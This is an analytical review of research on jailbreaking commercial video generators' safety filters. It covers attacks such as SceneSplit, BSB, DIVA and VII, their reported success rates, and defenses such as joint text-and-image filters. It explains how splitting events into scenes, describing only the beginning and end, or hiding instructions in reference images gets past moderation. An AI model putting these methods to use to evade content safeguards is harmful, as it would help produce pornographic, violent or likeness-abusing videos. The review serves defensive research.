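Harmless cues can add up quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1 in 100 videos of a garden party with balloons includes a burst, so the odds are 1 to 99, and that a bang is 50 times as common in videos with a burst as in those without. Adding a bang to the description raises the odds to 50 to 99, or a probability of about 34%. If startled guests are ten times as common in videos with a burst, adding them too raises the probability to about 83%. Startled guests without the bang would raise it to only about 9%. This arithmetic assumes that the cues are independent evidence, which real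 cues rarely are. Ying and colleagues make a similar simplification when they write the probability of the forbidden event as a product with one factor for each kind of cue.

The experiments suggest that the elements work together. On the video service Hailuo, removing the neutral scene reduced the success rate to zero in 9 of the 14 categories. Removing either of the other two kinds of element also cut it sharply.

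SPARK is also a black-box attack. Its search used five or six videos per request on average. Before the service made any video, a language model rejected prompts that looked harmful. The team tested the attack on 700 plain requests from T2VSafetyBench. The table gives success rates on four commercial services. Its last column comes from the paper's first version, which repeated the attack with the same settings on a sample of 210 requests while testing variations.

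| Service | Plain requests | DACA | SPARK | SPARK, smaller sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixverse | 28% | 29% | 52% | 38% |
| Hailuo | 33% | 31% | 60% | 48% |
| Kling | 35% | 33% | 58% | 34% |
| Seedance | 34% | 27% | 52% | 34% |

The reported average gain of 23% matches the main results, in which the average success rate was 32.5% for plain requests and 55.5% for SPARK, a difference of 23 percentage points. Pornography accounted for about a fifth of this gain, with success rates rising from 14–32% to 82–94%.

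SPARK averaged only 38.5% on the smaller sample, which casts doubt on the size of the gain. If plain requests did as well on that sample as on the full set, the gain would be 6 points. For pornographic requests on Hailuo, SPARK's success rate was 94% in the main test and 53% in the smaller one, and chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap this large. Some of the gain may also come from the extra videos that the search makes, which give SPARK more chances to succeed. SPARK very probably does better than a plain request, but 23 points looks like the upper end of a wide range.

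### When the meaning fades

Vaguer wording helps a prompt pass the input filter but makes a harmful video less likely, so too much rewording can lower the overall success rate. Suppose a plain request for a bursting balloon passes 30% of the time and 80% of the resulting videos show a burst. Ignoring the output filter, the success rate is 24%. A moderately reworded prompt might pass 70% of the time and show a burst in 60% of the videos, for a rate of 42%. A heavily reworded prompt, such as one about a garden where something surprising happens, might pass 95% of the time but show a burst in only 10% of the videos, for a rate of 9.5%, which is lower than the plain request's.

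Ying and colleagues found this pattern when they varied how much weight their search gave to the original meaning. With no weight on it, success fell to between 0% and 2% on all four services, because the videos no longer showed what the attacker had asked for. With too much weight, success also fell, from 34% to 20% on Kling. Requiring prompts to look almost perfectly innocent also lowered success, to about 6% to 17%, because the search discarded most of the prompts that would have worked.

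The same trade-off helps explain DACA's poor record on video. Rewording helps when the filter was blocking the original words, but otherwise it mostly makes the request less clear. On Kling, plain requests for gore succeeded 92% of the time in the main test, which left little room for improvement, and DACA's reworded requests succeeded 52% of the time. On Pixverse, plain requests in the copyright category succeeded only 2% of the time, and DACA's succeeded 28% of the time.

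Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-Bench*, found a related drawback of rewording in generators that start from a supplied image. Reworded prompts lowered video quality because the models could not follow the altered text. Better generators will probably follow indirect descriptions more accurately, so this limit on rewording should weaken over time.

### Why a longer word list does not close the gap

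A word list misses synonyms it doesn't contain, even if moderators add the words of each reworded prompt they find. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) tested a word list on prompts for image generators. They had a language model write prompts around hundreds of harmful concepts, along with a matching harmless version of each, and then replaced the harmful terms with synonyms. The list classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly when they contained the listed terms and 54.9% when they contained synonyms, where guessing would give 50%. On a second set of 145 concepts, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 48.2%. Accuracy below 50% on a balanced set means the list blocked a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones.

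The team's own filter, which compares encodings of prompts with those of listed concepts, was about 83% accurate on the synonyms. Halving the list reduced its accuracy on another set of prompts from 79.4% to 60.0%, so a longer list helps, particularly if the filter compares meanings.

But a prompt like the one about the thorn uses ordinary words. To block it, a service would have to add "thorn", "rubber" or "shreds" to its list, and would then refuse videos about roses, car tyres or paper recycling. If 1,000 prompts a day mention thorns and two of them are meant to show something bursting, blocking "thorn" would wrongly refuse 998 prompts to stop those two, whose users could write "nail" instead. Huang and colleagues argue that, for image generators, listing every substitute is impractical because attackers can keep writing new ones, and that suppressing a concept broadly damages harmless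 things that look like it.

Rewording also doesn't require a sophisticated search. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested simple rephrasings that an ordinary user could write, with no software to refine them, and report success rates of up to 74.47% on image generators. They counted a request as successful if at least one of several pictures was unsafe, which raises the figure. The best automated attack in their comparison averaged 86.56% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the simplest methods come fairly close.

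SPARK's prompts are even harder for a word list to catch, since they need not contain any synonym for the forbidden event. Ying and colleagues had GPT-4 screen the prompts for harmful intent, which a word list cannot do. On Seedance, this reduced the success rate of DACA, the next best attack, to 6.0%. SPARK still succeeded 30.0% of the time, close to its 34% without screening on a sample of the same size.

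## Attacks that spread the harmful event over time

The sentence about a balloon and a thorn got past a word list partly because it described only the balloon before the burst and the rubber afterwards, and the generator added the burst. Some attacks depend entirely on the generator filling in what the prompt omits. They split a forbidden event into individually harmless moments, or describe only what comes before and after it.

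The gap is specific to video. An image generator given descriptions of a whole balloon in a living room and scraps of rubber on the floor could draw the balloon above the scraps and would not need to show a burst. A video generator has to get from the first scene to the second in a few seconds, and temporal consistency makes a burst the most likely transition.

If the balloon bursts in full view, an output filter can still catch the forbidden event by examining the frames that show it. But if the balloon drifts behind a sofa and bursts out of sight, no frame shows anything forbidden, and viewers understand what happened only from the order of the frames.

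### Harm that exists only in a sequence

Played backwards, the clip of the hidden burst shows scraps on a floor and then a whole balloon, as if someone had cleaned up and brought in a new one. The frames are the same, but their order no longer suggests a burst. Like T2VSafetyBench, the later benchmark *VMDT* (2025) treats harm that appears only when frames are seen in sequence as a risk specific to video.

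Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, tested whether people see this kind of harm. They used an open video model to generate 61 clips that an AI judge rated harmful, but in which a filter found nothing wrong after sampling eight frames from each. They mixed these with 64 harmless clips and recruited 110 participants, each of whom saw the material in only one form. The table gives the share of ratings above 50 on a harm scale from 0 to 100.

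| What participants saw | Suspect clips | Harmless clips |
|---|---|---|
| Video in its original order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills in order | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Video with its frames shuffled | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Video in reverse | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| A single frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

In 29 of the 61 clips, the filter would have passed every frame, not just the eight it sampled. Participants who saw a single frame from one of these clips rated it harmful 5.4% of the time, about as often as a frame from a harmless clip, so the harm lies in the order of the frames. Reversed clips were rated even less harmful than shuffled ones, although their motion is still smooth, so the low ratings for shuffled clips are not just a reaction to jumbled footage. The study does not show how common such clips are, because the team picked clips its judge had already found harmful, and the question to participants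 mentioned unsafe actions that emerge from a sequence.

To find out how common they are, the team gave the same open model 52 benchmark requests from the sequential-action category, in which an unsafe action is split into harmless stages. Of the videos generated from plain requests, 12.5% were harmful and passed both a word list and the frame filter. For 32.7% of the requests, at least one of four videos did so. No plain request succeeded in the coherent-contextual category, where the harm comes from a link between otherwise innocent elements. A video model can easily show the stages of an action in order, but it apparently does poorly at implying a connection between unrelated things.

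Dividing the sequential-action requests into scenes did not help the attack, which succeeded in 12.0% of videos. Cao, Guo and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs no prompt engineering to exploit this blind spot. The test used 52 requests, too few to rule out a modest benefit. There was also little for scene splitting to hide, because requests in these categories are already worded indirectly and the word list blocked only 4% of the plain requests.

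### Dividing the event into scenes

Scene splitting helps an attacker more when the request is explicit. SceneSplit, which Lee and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses a language model to divide a forbidden event into a few consecutive scenes and soften the wording of each. For the balloon rule, the scenes might show a child carrying a balloon into a kitchen, the balloon drifting towards a cactus on the windowsill, the child flinching, and scraps of rubber in the sink.

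This black-box attack uses only text. If the service refuses the prompt or returns a harmless video, the software revises one of the scenes and tries again, up to 15 times per request. It also records which approaches worked and reuses them for similar requests.

Lee and colleagues tested SceneSplit on 220 requests, 20 from each of 11 categories in T2VSafetyBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. They compared it with plain requests and with RPG-RT, an attack designed for image generators, which also had up to 15 attempts.

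| Service | Plain requests | RPG-RT | SceneSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 30.5% | 34.1% | 68.6% |
| Luma Ray2 | 39.5% | 52.3% | 77.2% |
| Veo 2 | 33.1% | 61.8% | 78.2% |
| Kling 1.0 | 37.2% | 57.7% | 78.6% |
| Hailuo | 40.9% | 55.9% | 84.1% |

Much of the gap in the table comes from SceneSplit's retries, since plain requests had only one attempt. When SceneSplit also had only one attempt, it succeeded 42.7% of the time on Veo 2 and 56.4% on Hailuo, 10 to 16 points better than plain requests. Most of that gain came from dividing the event. Dividing the event without softening the wording succeeded 37.7% of the time on Veo 2 and 53.6% on Hailuo. Softening the wording without dividing the event succeeded 30.0% and 42.7% of the time, little different from plain requests.

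The retries helped mainly because the software could learn from each result. On Veo 2, the attack succeeded 46.4% of the time when each of five attempts began with a completely new set of scenes, and 60.9% of the time when the software instead revised one scene in response to the previous result. Giving less detailed reasons for refusals might weaken this kind of attack, although the attacker can still see whether a video arrives and what it shows.

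The team also tested whether scenes become dangerous in combination. It chose five SceneSplit prompts with three scenes each and generated three videos per prompt for every subset of scenes, or 15 videos per subset. Individual scenes produced 1, 1 and 2 unsafe videos out of 15, pairs produced 4 or 5, and all three together produced 11.

These figures allow a rough check. If the three scenes acted independently, so that an unsafe video resulted whenever at least one of them led to harm by itself, the expected share of unsafe videos would be

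1 − (14/15) × (14/15) × (13/15) ≈ 25%

or about 4 videos out of 15. The actual share was 73%. Fifteen videos per subset is a small sample and the researchers chose the prompts themselves, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the scenes work together. Captions of the videos also became more alike as the team added scenes, which fits its idea that each scene narrows the range of possible videos.

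Splitting a request into scenes does more than hide it from a filter. On LTX-Video, an open model with no filter, plain requests succeeded 41.3% of the time and SceneSplit 82.3%. Since there was no filter to evade, the gain must have come from extra attempts and from prompts that led the model to the harmful event more reliably. In the earlier formula, scene splitting can raise both P(I), the chance that a prompt is accepted, and P(H | I), the chance that an accepted prompt produces harm, whereas rewording usually raises one but lowers the other.

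SceneSplit works less well when the harm depends on a particular person or character. Lee and colleagues note that softer wording removes the details that identify a public figure or copyrighted design, so the output only vaguely resembles the target. Their 11 categories leave out public figures and copyright, which raises the averages in the table.

### Describing only the beginning and the end

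A scene-by-scene prompt still describes how the event progresses, so a careful reader might guess where it is heading. *Two Frames Matter* (March 2026) and *Between Safe Boundaries* (July 2026) also omit that progression, giving the video model a beginning and an end and leaving it to generate the middle.

Chen and colleagues express the risk as a sum over everything that could happen in between. With slightly simplified notation, where b is the description of the beginning, e that of the end, z a possible middle, and U the set of middles that contain forbidden content, the chance of an unsafe video is approximately

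P(unsafe | b, e) ≈ Σ P(z | b, e), summed over all z in U

A made-up example shows how much the ending matters. Suppose 2% of party videos that open on a whole balloon include a burst. Suppose also that 90% of the videos with a burst end on scraps of rubber, compared with 0.1% of the others. Among 10,000 videos that open this way, 200 include a burst, and 180 of those end on scraps, as do about 10 of the other 9,800. If the prompt asks for both the whole balloon and the scraps, the chance of a burst is therefore about 180 in 190, or 95%, compared with 2% for the balloon alone.

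Chen and colleagues built on this idea with an attack that reduces a request to its first and last frames, then replaces the remaining sensitive words. On 700 plain requests from T2VSafetyBench, it succeeded 52% of the time on Pixverse, 60% on Hailuo, 49% on Kling and 45% on Seedance, compared with 28% to 35% for the unchanged requests. Its lead over the strongest rival attack, an early version of SPARK, ranged from 1 percentage point on Seedance to 12 on Hailuo.

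The team then removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. The rates below are averages over the four services.

| Version of the attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| First and last frame, softened wording | 52% |
| The same, with a middle frame described as well | 31.5% |
| First and last frame, original wording | 21% |
| Whole event, softened wording | 15% |

Describing the middle lowered the success rate by about 20 points. That fits the idea that the attack works because of what the prompt leaves out, although a third description also gives the input filter more text to check. Softer wording alone and two explicit frames alone both did worse than plain requests, which averaged 32.5%. The first makes the event less clear to the generator, and the second still contains words that a filter can recognise. The reduced versions ran on only 350 requests, while the full attack's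 figure matches the one from all 700, so the exact drops are uncertain.

The study's judging standard favored the attacker. GPT-4o examined a frame from every half second of video, and one unsafe frame counted as a success, so every successful video had visibly unsafe content in at least one frame. According to Chen and colleagues' own survey, all four services check finished videos, so their output filters either did not sample those frames or applied a more permissive standard than the judge.

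BSB, the attack in *Between Safe Boundaries*, uses the same gap but searches for the best pair of descriptions before it makes a video. A language model writes pairs of descriptions, one of the situation just before the forbidden event and one of the situation just after. Other models then predict what would happen in between, and the attack favors pairs for which the predicted event is harmful and close to the original request. Both descriptions must also pass a text filter that the attacker runs locally. The attack occasionally generates a video to check the predictions.

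Peng and colleagues tested BSB on 700 requests across all 14 categories of T2VSafetyBench, with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Service | Plain requests | SceneSplit | BSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 39.2% | 56.0% | 69.6% |
| Sora 2 | 32.7% | 52.3% | 60.4% |
| Seedance | 36.1% | 51.4% | 61.3% |
| Kling 1 | 35.3% | 56.0% | 64.6% |

The headline improvement of 18.6% over the best rival is relative and amounts to about 10 percentage points. SceneSplit did worse here than in its designers' tests, partly because this set includes the categories they left out. Counting only the 11 categories they tested, its average on Sora 2 would be about 61% instead of 52.3%.

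In experiments on Veo 3.1, applying the search to the original prompt, without the two-boundary idea, cut BSB's success rate from 69.6% to 45.2%, only 6 points better than plain requests. Replacing the structured search with a simpler one reduced it to 52.7%. Without the occasional video checks, BSB still succeeded 60.4% of the time but needed an average of 5.28 videos per request instead of 2.46. An average of 2.46 would fit within even a fairly strict limit on attempts.

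BSB gained most in some of the categories that services guard most closely. Its success rate on pornographic requests rose from 34% to 90% on Veo 3.1 and from 4% to 42% on Sora 2. Public figures and copyright remained difficult, with rates between 14% and 36%. A viewer who sees a balloon and then scraps can infer that it burst, but scenes from before and after an event cannot imply a particular celebrity's face. SceneSplit did better than BSB on sequential action, with 68% against 54% on Sora 2 and 72% against 68% on Kling. When a harm consists of several steps in a particular order, a prompt that describes only the start and end may not produce all of them.

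### Why scoring the whole prompt helps only partly

One possible defense is to score the whole prompt instead of checking each moment separately. To test this, Lee and colleagues ran their original requests and the split prompts from the final attempt on Veo 2 through OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for harmfulness from 0 to 1.

| Category | Original request | Split prompt as a whole | Average single scene |
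|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Gore | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Pornography | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Borderline pornography | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Discrimination | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

For violence, the whole split prompt scored more than five times as high as its average scene, so a filter that checks scenes one by one misses most of the evidence. But the whole split prompt scored well below the original request. Going by these averages, a service that blocked everything above 0.3 would stop the original violent requests and allow the split ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would stop both, but it would also block harmless prompts that score between 0.2 and 0.3.

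The benefit of splitting a prompt also depends on the category. A split pornographic prompt still scored 0.52, probably because it has to mention bodies and contact somewhere. A split discriminatory prompt scored 0.03, no higher than its scenes did separately, because an insulting gesture can consist entirely of ordinary movements. SceneSplit's results fit this pattern: it succeeded on 10% to 60% of pornographic requests, depending on the service, and on 50% to 80% of discriminatory ones.

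Stronger text filters have similar trouble. In *TEAR*, a tool to help developers find such weaknesses before release, He, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write prompts that text filters rate as safe but that lead to harmful videos through the order of events. On 390 forbidden requests, the tool succeeded 82.3% of the time on HunyuanVideo and 80.5% on Wan 2.2, both open models. Three text filters, including Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying unsafe text, each passed between 94% and 97% of the prompts, even though they checked the complete prompt. An outside attacker may lack the feedback from many generated videos used to train the tool, but the prompts it produces are ordinary text that anyone could submit.

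In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that should be better still. They asked a large model that handles text and video whether a service should refuse each request. It blocked 366 of 374 unsafe benchmark requests and none of the 225 harmless ones.

They then had the same model rewrite the requests it had blocked as neutral descriptions of what a camera would record. In up to eight tries per request, it produced a version that passed the filter for 154 of the 366. The videos from these versions averaged about 15 harmful frames out of 81, compared with 46 for the benchmark's unsafe requests. The filter therefore gave some protection even against an attacker who could consult it freely, because more than half of the requests never passed and the rest lost much of their harmful content.

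The filter did much worse on a separate set of 509 requests, which the team wrote with an unsafe intention but without naming the harm, and blocked only 21.8% of them. It also blocked 20.8% of plainly benign requests on risky subjects, so a refusal was almost no evidence of unsafe intent. The filter had been accurate on the benchmark because the unsafe requests there name the harm explicitly.

### What a filter would have to predict

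To catch these cases before generation, an input filter would have to estimate what the generator will make of a prompt. If P(v | c) is the chance that the generator turns prompt c into video v, and B(v) is 1 for a video that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, then the quantity it needs is

risk(c) = Σ P(v | c) × B(v), summed over all possible videos v

The prompt's wording affects this number only through the videos it produces. A prompt about a balloon and some scraps may therefore carry far more risk than one about a burst balloon in a dictionary illustration.

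No filter can compute the sum exactly, but BSB's search shows that a rough estimate is possible. Using only text, the search predicts the missing middle from two descriptions and scores that prediction for harm. With these predictions and no video checks, the attack reached a success rate of 60.4%. A service could run the same step on incoming prompts, using a small fraction of the computation needed to generate a video. Some services already use rewriters to add detail to short prompts. These could serve the same purpose if they had to spell out what happens between the described moments and the filter checked the expanded prompt.

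For the balloon, such a filter would need to check whether any moment shows a burst, whether the change between moments implies one, and whether the scene is likely to lead to one after the description ends. *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a defence that rewrites risky prompts, scores the same three things and calls harm that the generator adds in this way "temporally emergent risk".

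The estimate also depends on the generator, since a model that draws balloons badly may never show a convincing burst. But existing results suggest that generators have much in common. When He and colleagues took prompts developed on one of five video models and ran them on the other four, the prompts succeeded 76.4% of the time on average, and never less than 68.5%. One predictor might therefore work for several models, though it would need to be retested after each upgrade.

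The task is harder because each video starts from fresh random noise. When Cao, Guo and colleagues made two videos from each prompt, for 32% of requests only one of the two was a harmful clip that the frame filter would pass. Even an ideal input filter could therefore give only the probability of such a clip, and the service would have to decide how much risk justifies a refusal.

For some requests, no refusal threshold would work well. In the study by Cao, Ding and colleagues, 21.2% of requests with an unsafe intention led to harmful video, as did 23.8% of benign requests on risky subjects. The same detectors flagged only 2.7% of ordinary footage from harmless prompts, so false alarms explain little of this. The generator was a small open model, and a better one might add less harmful content that users didn't request. But if both kinds of request carry the same risk, a filter based on risk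 will refuse both, and a filter based on intention will allow benign requests that lead to harmful video, such as a parent's request for a party video that ends with a balloon bursting.

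## Attacks that use a reference image

Nearly all leading video generators now accept a reference image along with the text prompt, so an attacker can put part of a forbidden request in the picture and the rest in the text.

Suppose a user of the balloon service uploads a photograph of a hand holding a pin, with a balloon just to its right, and writes that the hand moves slowly to the right. Neither the photograph nor the sentence breaks the rule "no bursting balloons", but the video will probably show a burst. The table gives the likely result of each combination when a second photograph and a second sentence are added.

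| Picture | "The hand moves to the right" | "The hand stays still" |
|---|---|---|
| Hand with a pin, balloon to its right | burst | no burst |
| Hand with a ribbon, balloon to its right | no burst | no burst |

A service that checks pictures and text separately can block the video of the burst only by refusing the pin photograph or the sentence about the moving hand, and either refusal also blocks a harmless video. Better tuning does not help, because a filter that receives only one of the inputs has to block a whole row or column of the table.

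SafeGen-Bench, a benchmark by Ma, Liu and colleagues, measures how often this happens. It contains 392 pairs of a starting picture and a prompt, in ten categories of harm. The team took most pictures from public image and video collections, had GPT-4 draft the prompts, and checked the pairs by hand. In many pairs, the picture and the prompt each look harmless. One picture shows hands next to a kitchen knife, and the prompt alone determines whether the video shows cooking or self-harm.

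The team ran Llama Guard on the prompts and LLaVA-Guard, a similar model for images, on the starting frames. Used alone, the guards failed 80% of the time across seven of the ten categories. They did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the prompt usually has to mention the harmful act, but the text guard still caught only 35% of the self-harm prompts. It caught none of the misinformation prompts.

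The team also ran the pairs through five video models, and an AI judge scored how unsafe each video was from 0 to 100. Runway's Gen-3 Turbo averaged 17.1 and Kling 1.0 averaged 24.7, while the three open models averaged between 31.0 and 44.5. These averages are not attack success rates. Gen-3 Turbo followed the prompts least well, so its score is probably low partly because it failed to generate what they asked for, as with the weaker models in T2VSafetyBench. All five models date from around 2024. Current models follow pictures and prompts more closely, so the same pairs would probably score higher on them unless the filters have improved too.

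### Why a picture holds the video to the request

Developers train image-to-video models to keep the whole clip consistent with the reference image. Li and colleagues call the result the visual anchoring effect. In their experiment on Wan 2.2, videos generated with a reference image stayed closer to the forbidden request than videos generated from text alone.

The team also measured how much ten videos made from the same input differ from one another. If eᵢ is the numerical encoding of a caption for video i, then

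dispersion = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of different videos

The value, which is 0 if all ten captions mean the same thing, was 0.57 with text alone and 0.27 with a reference image. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because ten videos that open on the same frame will share a subject and a setting whether or not the request is harmful.

Less variation among the generated videos helps an attacker who pays for each attempt, since the result depends less on luck. It could also help a defender, because a filter that receives both the text and the image has less randomness to account for when it predicts the video.

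A picture can also pull a video away from harm. Li and colleagues kept the text of their attack fixed on Wan and changed only the picture:

| Picture supplied with the same text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| Plain white | 58.0% |
| Unrelated to the request | 28.6% |
| Matched to the request | 73.7% |

The unrelated picture cut the success rate almost in half, although the text still described the harmful movement. So a reference image gives extra weight to whatever it shows, whether harmful or harmless, and a service could make its videos safer by replacing or editing suspicious pictures.

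### Splitting a request between picture and text

DIVA, an attack that Li and colleagues designed around this effect, splits a forbidden request into a still scene and a movement. An image generator draws the scene, and the text describes only the movement. The attack is black-box and makes one attempt per request. Before that attempt, the attacker's own software prepares several versions, runs them through local filters, and predicts the video each would produce.

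The team tested DIVA on 280 requests, 20 from each category of T2VSafetyBench. The table compares DIVA with plain requests and with SceneSplit, the text-only attack that divides an event into scenes.

| Service | Plain requests | SceneSplit | DIVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 47.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 42.9% | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| Sora 2 | 41.4% | 58.2% | 62.1% |

An AI judge produced these figures, and human assessors gave similar totals for DIVA. DIVA leads SceneSplit by 12 to 14 percentage points on Grok Imagine and Hailuo. On Sora 2 it leads by 3.9 points, or 11 of 280 requests, which could be chance, and SceneSplit did better in five of the 14 categories. Sora 2 limits photorealistic pictures of people, which may have weakened DIVA because it depends on an uploaded picture.

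DIVA did comparatively well on public figures, where text-only attacks perform poorly. Its success rates were 65% on Grok Imagine, 70% on Hailuo and 45% on Sora 2. A picture can show a face without naming anyone, so controls on real people's likenesses have to cover uploaded images as well as names.

Some of DIVA's gain must come from the generator producing the harm more reliably, because the success rate also rose on open models, which have no filters. It went from 57.6% for plain requests to 73.7% on Wan, from 67.7% to 72.6% on CogVideoX, and from 57.4% to 70.6% on VideoCrafter. The gains were 5 to 16 points on these models and 21 to 33 points on the commercial services. Getting past filters probably accounts for much of the difference, although the generators differ too. The paper also tested LTX-Video and Open-Sora, but their plain-request figures are identical in all 14 categories,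 probably because someone copied one column into the other by mistake, so at least one of those baselines is unreliable.

On Wan, the picture accounts for about half of the gain. When the team described both the still scene and the movement in text alone, 65.4% of requests succeeded, which is 8 points above the plain requests and 8 points below the full attack.

Li and colleagues then ran DIVA's inputs through three guard models.

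| Guard model | What it checks | Share of DIVA's inputs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 83.1% |
| LLaVA-Guard | picture | 77.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | both | 73.0% |

The guard that checks both inputs did best, by a small margin. If the text guard and the picture guard made their mistakes independently, 0.831 × 0.776, or about 64%, of the inputs would pass both, fewer than passed the joint guard. A model that receives the text and the picture together is therefore not necessarily stronger than two separate filters. It also has to judge what video the two would produce, and Llama Guard was designed to moderate conversations with chatbots. The team did not report how many plain requests or harmless pairs the guards let through, so the figures don't show how much of the pass rate comes from DIVA's disguise.

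More disguise did not always help the attacker. With one version of each request, 53% got past the local filters, and with the best of five, 85% did. But the success rate on Wan fell from 74% with the best of three to 67% with the best of five. Wan has no input filter, so the drop reflects only lost meaning, with the most innocent-looking pairs leading to harmful videos less often. On a filtered service, the higher pass rate might make up for this loss. The attack's own meaning score, which compares a predicted caption with the original request, stayed at about 0.68 throughout and did not reflect the decline.

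### Instructions and cues hidden in the picture

Some recent video models treat writing and drawn marks in a picture as instructions. A designer might use this to show where a car should drive. *VII* (2026) uses this ability as an attack. The attacker adds a mildly worded instruction to a harmless photograph and submits the edited image with a neutral prompt, so the prompt contains nothing to block. The attacker controls both inputs but has only black-box access to the service.

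The experiments covered four commercial services and about 200 requests paired with real photographs. For comparison, the team also submitted the openly worded requests, either in the prompt or written in the picture's margin. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of requests the service refused.

| Service | Open request in the prompt | Open request in the picture | VII |
|---|---|---|---|
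| Kling 2.5 | 36.0% / 3.0% | 42.0% / 1.5% | 81.5% / 1.0% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 34.5% / 11.0% | 39.5% / 15.0% | 51.0% / 0.0% |
| Veo 3.1 | 24.5% / 57.0% | 40.0% / 44.5% | 53.0% / 21.5% |
| PixVerse V5 | 29.0% / 30.0% | 38.0% / 0.0% | 83.5% / 0.0% |

PixVerse refused 30% of the open requests when they were written in the prompt and none when they were written in the picture. For sexual requests, the refusal rate dropped from 80% to zero. Its text filter evidently did not receive the words in the image. Veo refused 44.5% of the open requests written in the picture, including every sexual one, so its input filter apparently does read words in images.

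A service can close part of this gap cheaply by extracting text from uploaded images and sending it through the text filter. That would catch openly harmful requests, but it would do less against VII, whose instructions avoid the forbidden words. Even on Veo, VII succeeded 53.0% of the time. The extraction would also need to cover several languages, since VII succeeded on PixVerse 60.0% of the time with Chinese text and 57.0% with Japanese.

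*VII* also tested telling the video model to ignore any writing or marks in the picture. This reduced the attack's success rate only from 83.5% to 81.0% on PixVerse and from 81.5% to 75.0% on Kling. The request is just another instruction to the generator, and these generators gave priority to the picture.

The highest figures need some caution. A video counted as unsafe if any of three image classifiers flagged any sampled frame, a standard that favors the attacker. An AI judge that assessed the frames in sequence gave similar success rates of 86.5% on Kling and 86.0% on PixVerse. But on another set of requests, paired with computer-generated pictures, VII's success rate was only 47.5% to 63.5% based on the classifiers.

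VII does not disguise the finished video, and its designers acknowledge that ordinary output checks can readily detect it. The experiment used publicly available classifiers to judge the videos, so PixVerse delivered many that an off-the-shelf output filter would have flagged.

A reference image can also be used in an attack without containing any readable instruction. *TempJail* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) alters a harmless picture so that it still looks harmless, but neural networks that encode images represent part of it similarly to the forbidden scene. A neutral prompt then describes the movement. The attacker alters the picture on a local computer and needs only black-box access to the service. On 700 requests from T2VSafetyBench, the attack succeeded 58.6% of the time on Seedance, 62.6% on Veo, 63.4% on Kling and 65.5% on PixVerse.

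Most attempts failed when Lu and colleagues did not disguise the harm. The success rate was only 3% to 6% when the text was the original forbidden description, and 29% to 36% when the picture was openly harmful. So the services checked both inputs, and the attack succeeded because neither input looked harmful by itself. The alteration may also be a weakness of the attack, because it makes the picture resemble a forbidden scene to common image encoders. A filter that applied similar encoders to small parts of a picture might detect it, but Lu and colleagues did not test one.

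Lu and colleagues also reran VII on the same four services, though not always on the same versions. It succeeded on 45% to 54% of violent requests, compared with 74% to 98% on real photographs in its designers' own tests. The two sets of tests used different requests and pictures, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival's attack carefully, so the true success rate may lie between the two ranges. In both sets of tests, instructions in a picture worked better than plain requests.

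### Changing both inputs together

Some attacks search for changes to the text and the picture together. *RunawayEvil* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) starts from a harmless photograph and its caption. It edits both over several rounds, records which approaches worked, and learns which approach suits each kind of picture. The attack succeeds if the video is unsafe in any way, which is easier than producing one particular forbidden scene, as DIVA and TempJail attempt to do.

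On 200 photographs, the attack's success rate averaged 87.6% across four video models and three AI judges. Anyone can download all four models, although the abstract describes two of them, Open-Sora 2.0 and CogVideoX, as commercial. The figure therefore shows how easily the generators can be made to produce harmful videos, but it is weak evidence about the filters of a commercial service. When Lu and colleagues ran the attack on four commercial services, it succeeded 35% to 50% of the time, depending on the service and the category.

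The most useful result for defenders comes from switching parts of the attack off, which the team did on two of the models.

| What the attack could change | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Text only | 51.2% |
| Picture only | 47.8% |
| Both, without coordination | 79.7% |
| Both, coordinated | 87.2% |

Two inputs give an attacker two chances. If a change to the text and a change to the picture each led to harm independently, the expected rate for both would be

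1 − (1 − 0.512) × (1 − 0.478) ≈ 75%

The uncoordinated attack did slightly better than that, and coordination added another 7.5 points. Most of the advantage over a text-only attack therefore came from having another input to change, and only a small part from coordinating the changes. By the same figures, a service that secured only one of the inputs would still be open to an attack that works about half the time.

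The attack also depends heavily on feedback. It succeeded 87% of the time when it used each result to plan the next round, compared with 67% for ten rounds without feedback and 46% for one. Limiting repeated attempts with the same picture would remove some of that advantage.

### Checking text and picture together

The obvious remedy is a filter that judges the pair. For a text T and a picture I, a service that checks them separately refuses the request if

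f(T) > a or g(I) > b

where f and g are the two filters' scores and a and b are thresholds. Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptGuard*, use a single score, s(I, T, c), which measures how strongly the pair matches a forbidden concept c. Their system acts if

the largest s(I, T, c), over all listed concepts c, is above a threshold θ

The score can be high for a particular combination even if the same picture scores low with other texts, as the pin photograph requires.

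The system encodes the text and the picture as numbers and adjusts each encoding based on the other. It then weights the two encodings for each request and compares the result with a list of 200 concepts, such as shooting or self-harm. The team trained it on pairs of prompts and computer-generated pictures and compared it with two general models that handle text and images. They also tested two separate checks used together, the Latent Guard text filter for the prompt and a simple comparison with forbidden concepts for the picture.

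| Detector | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when only the picture is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptGuard | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| Separate text and picture checks | 91.9% | 77.3% |
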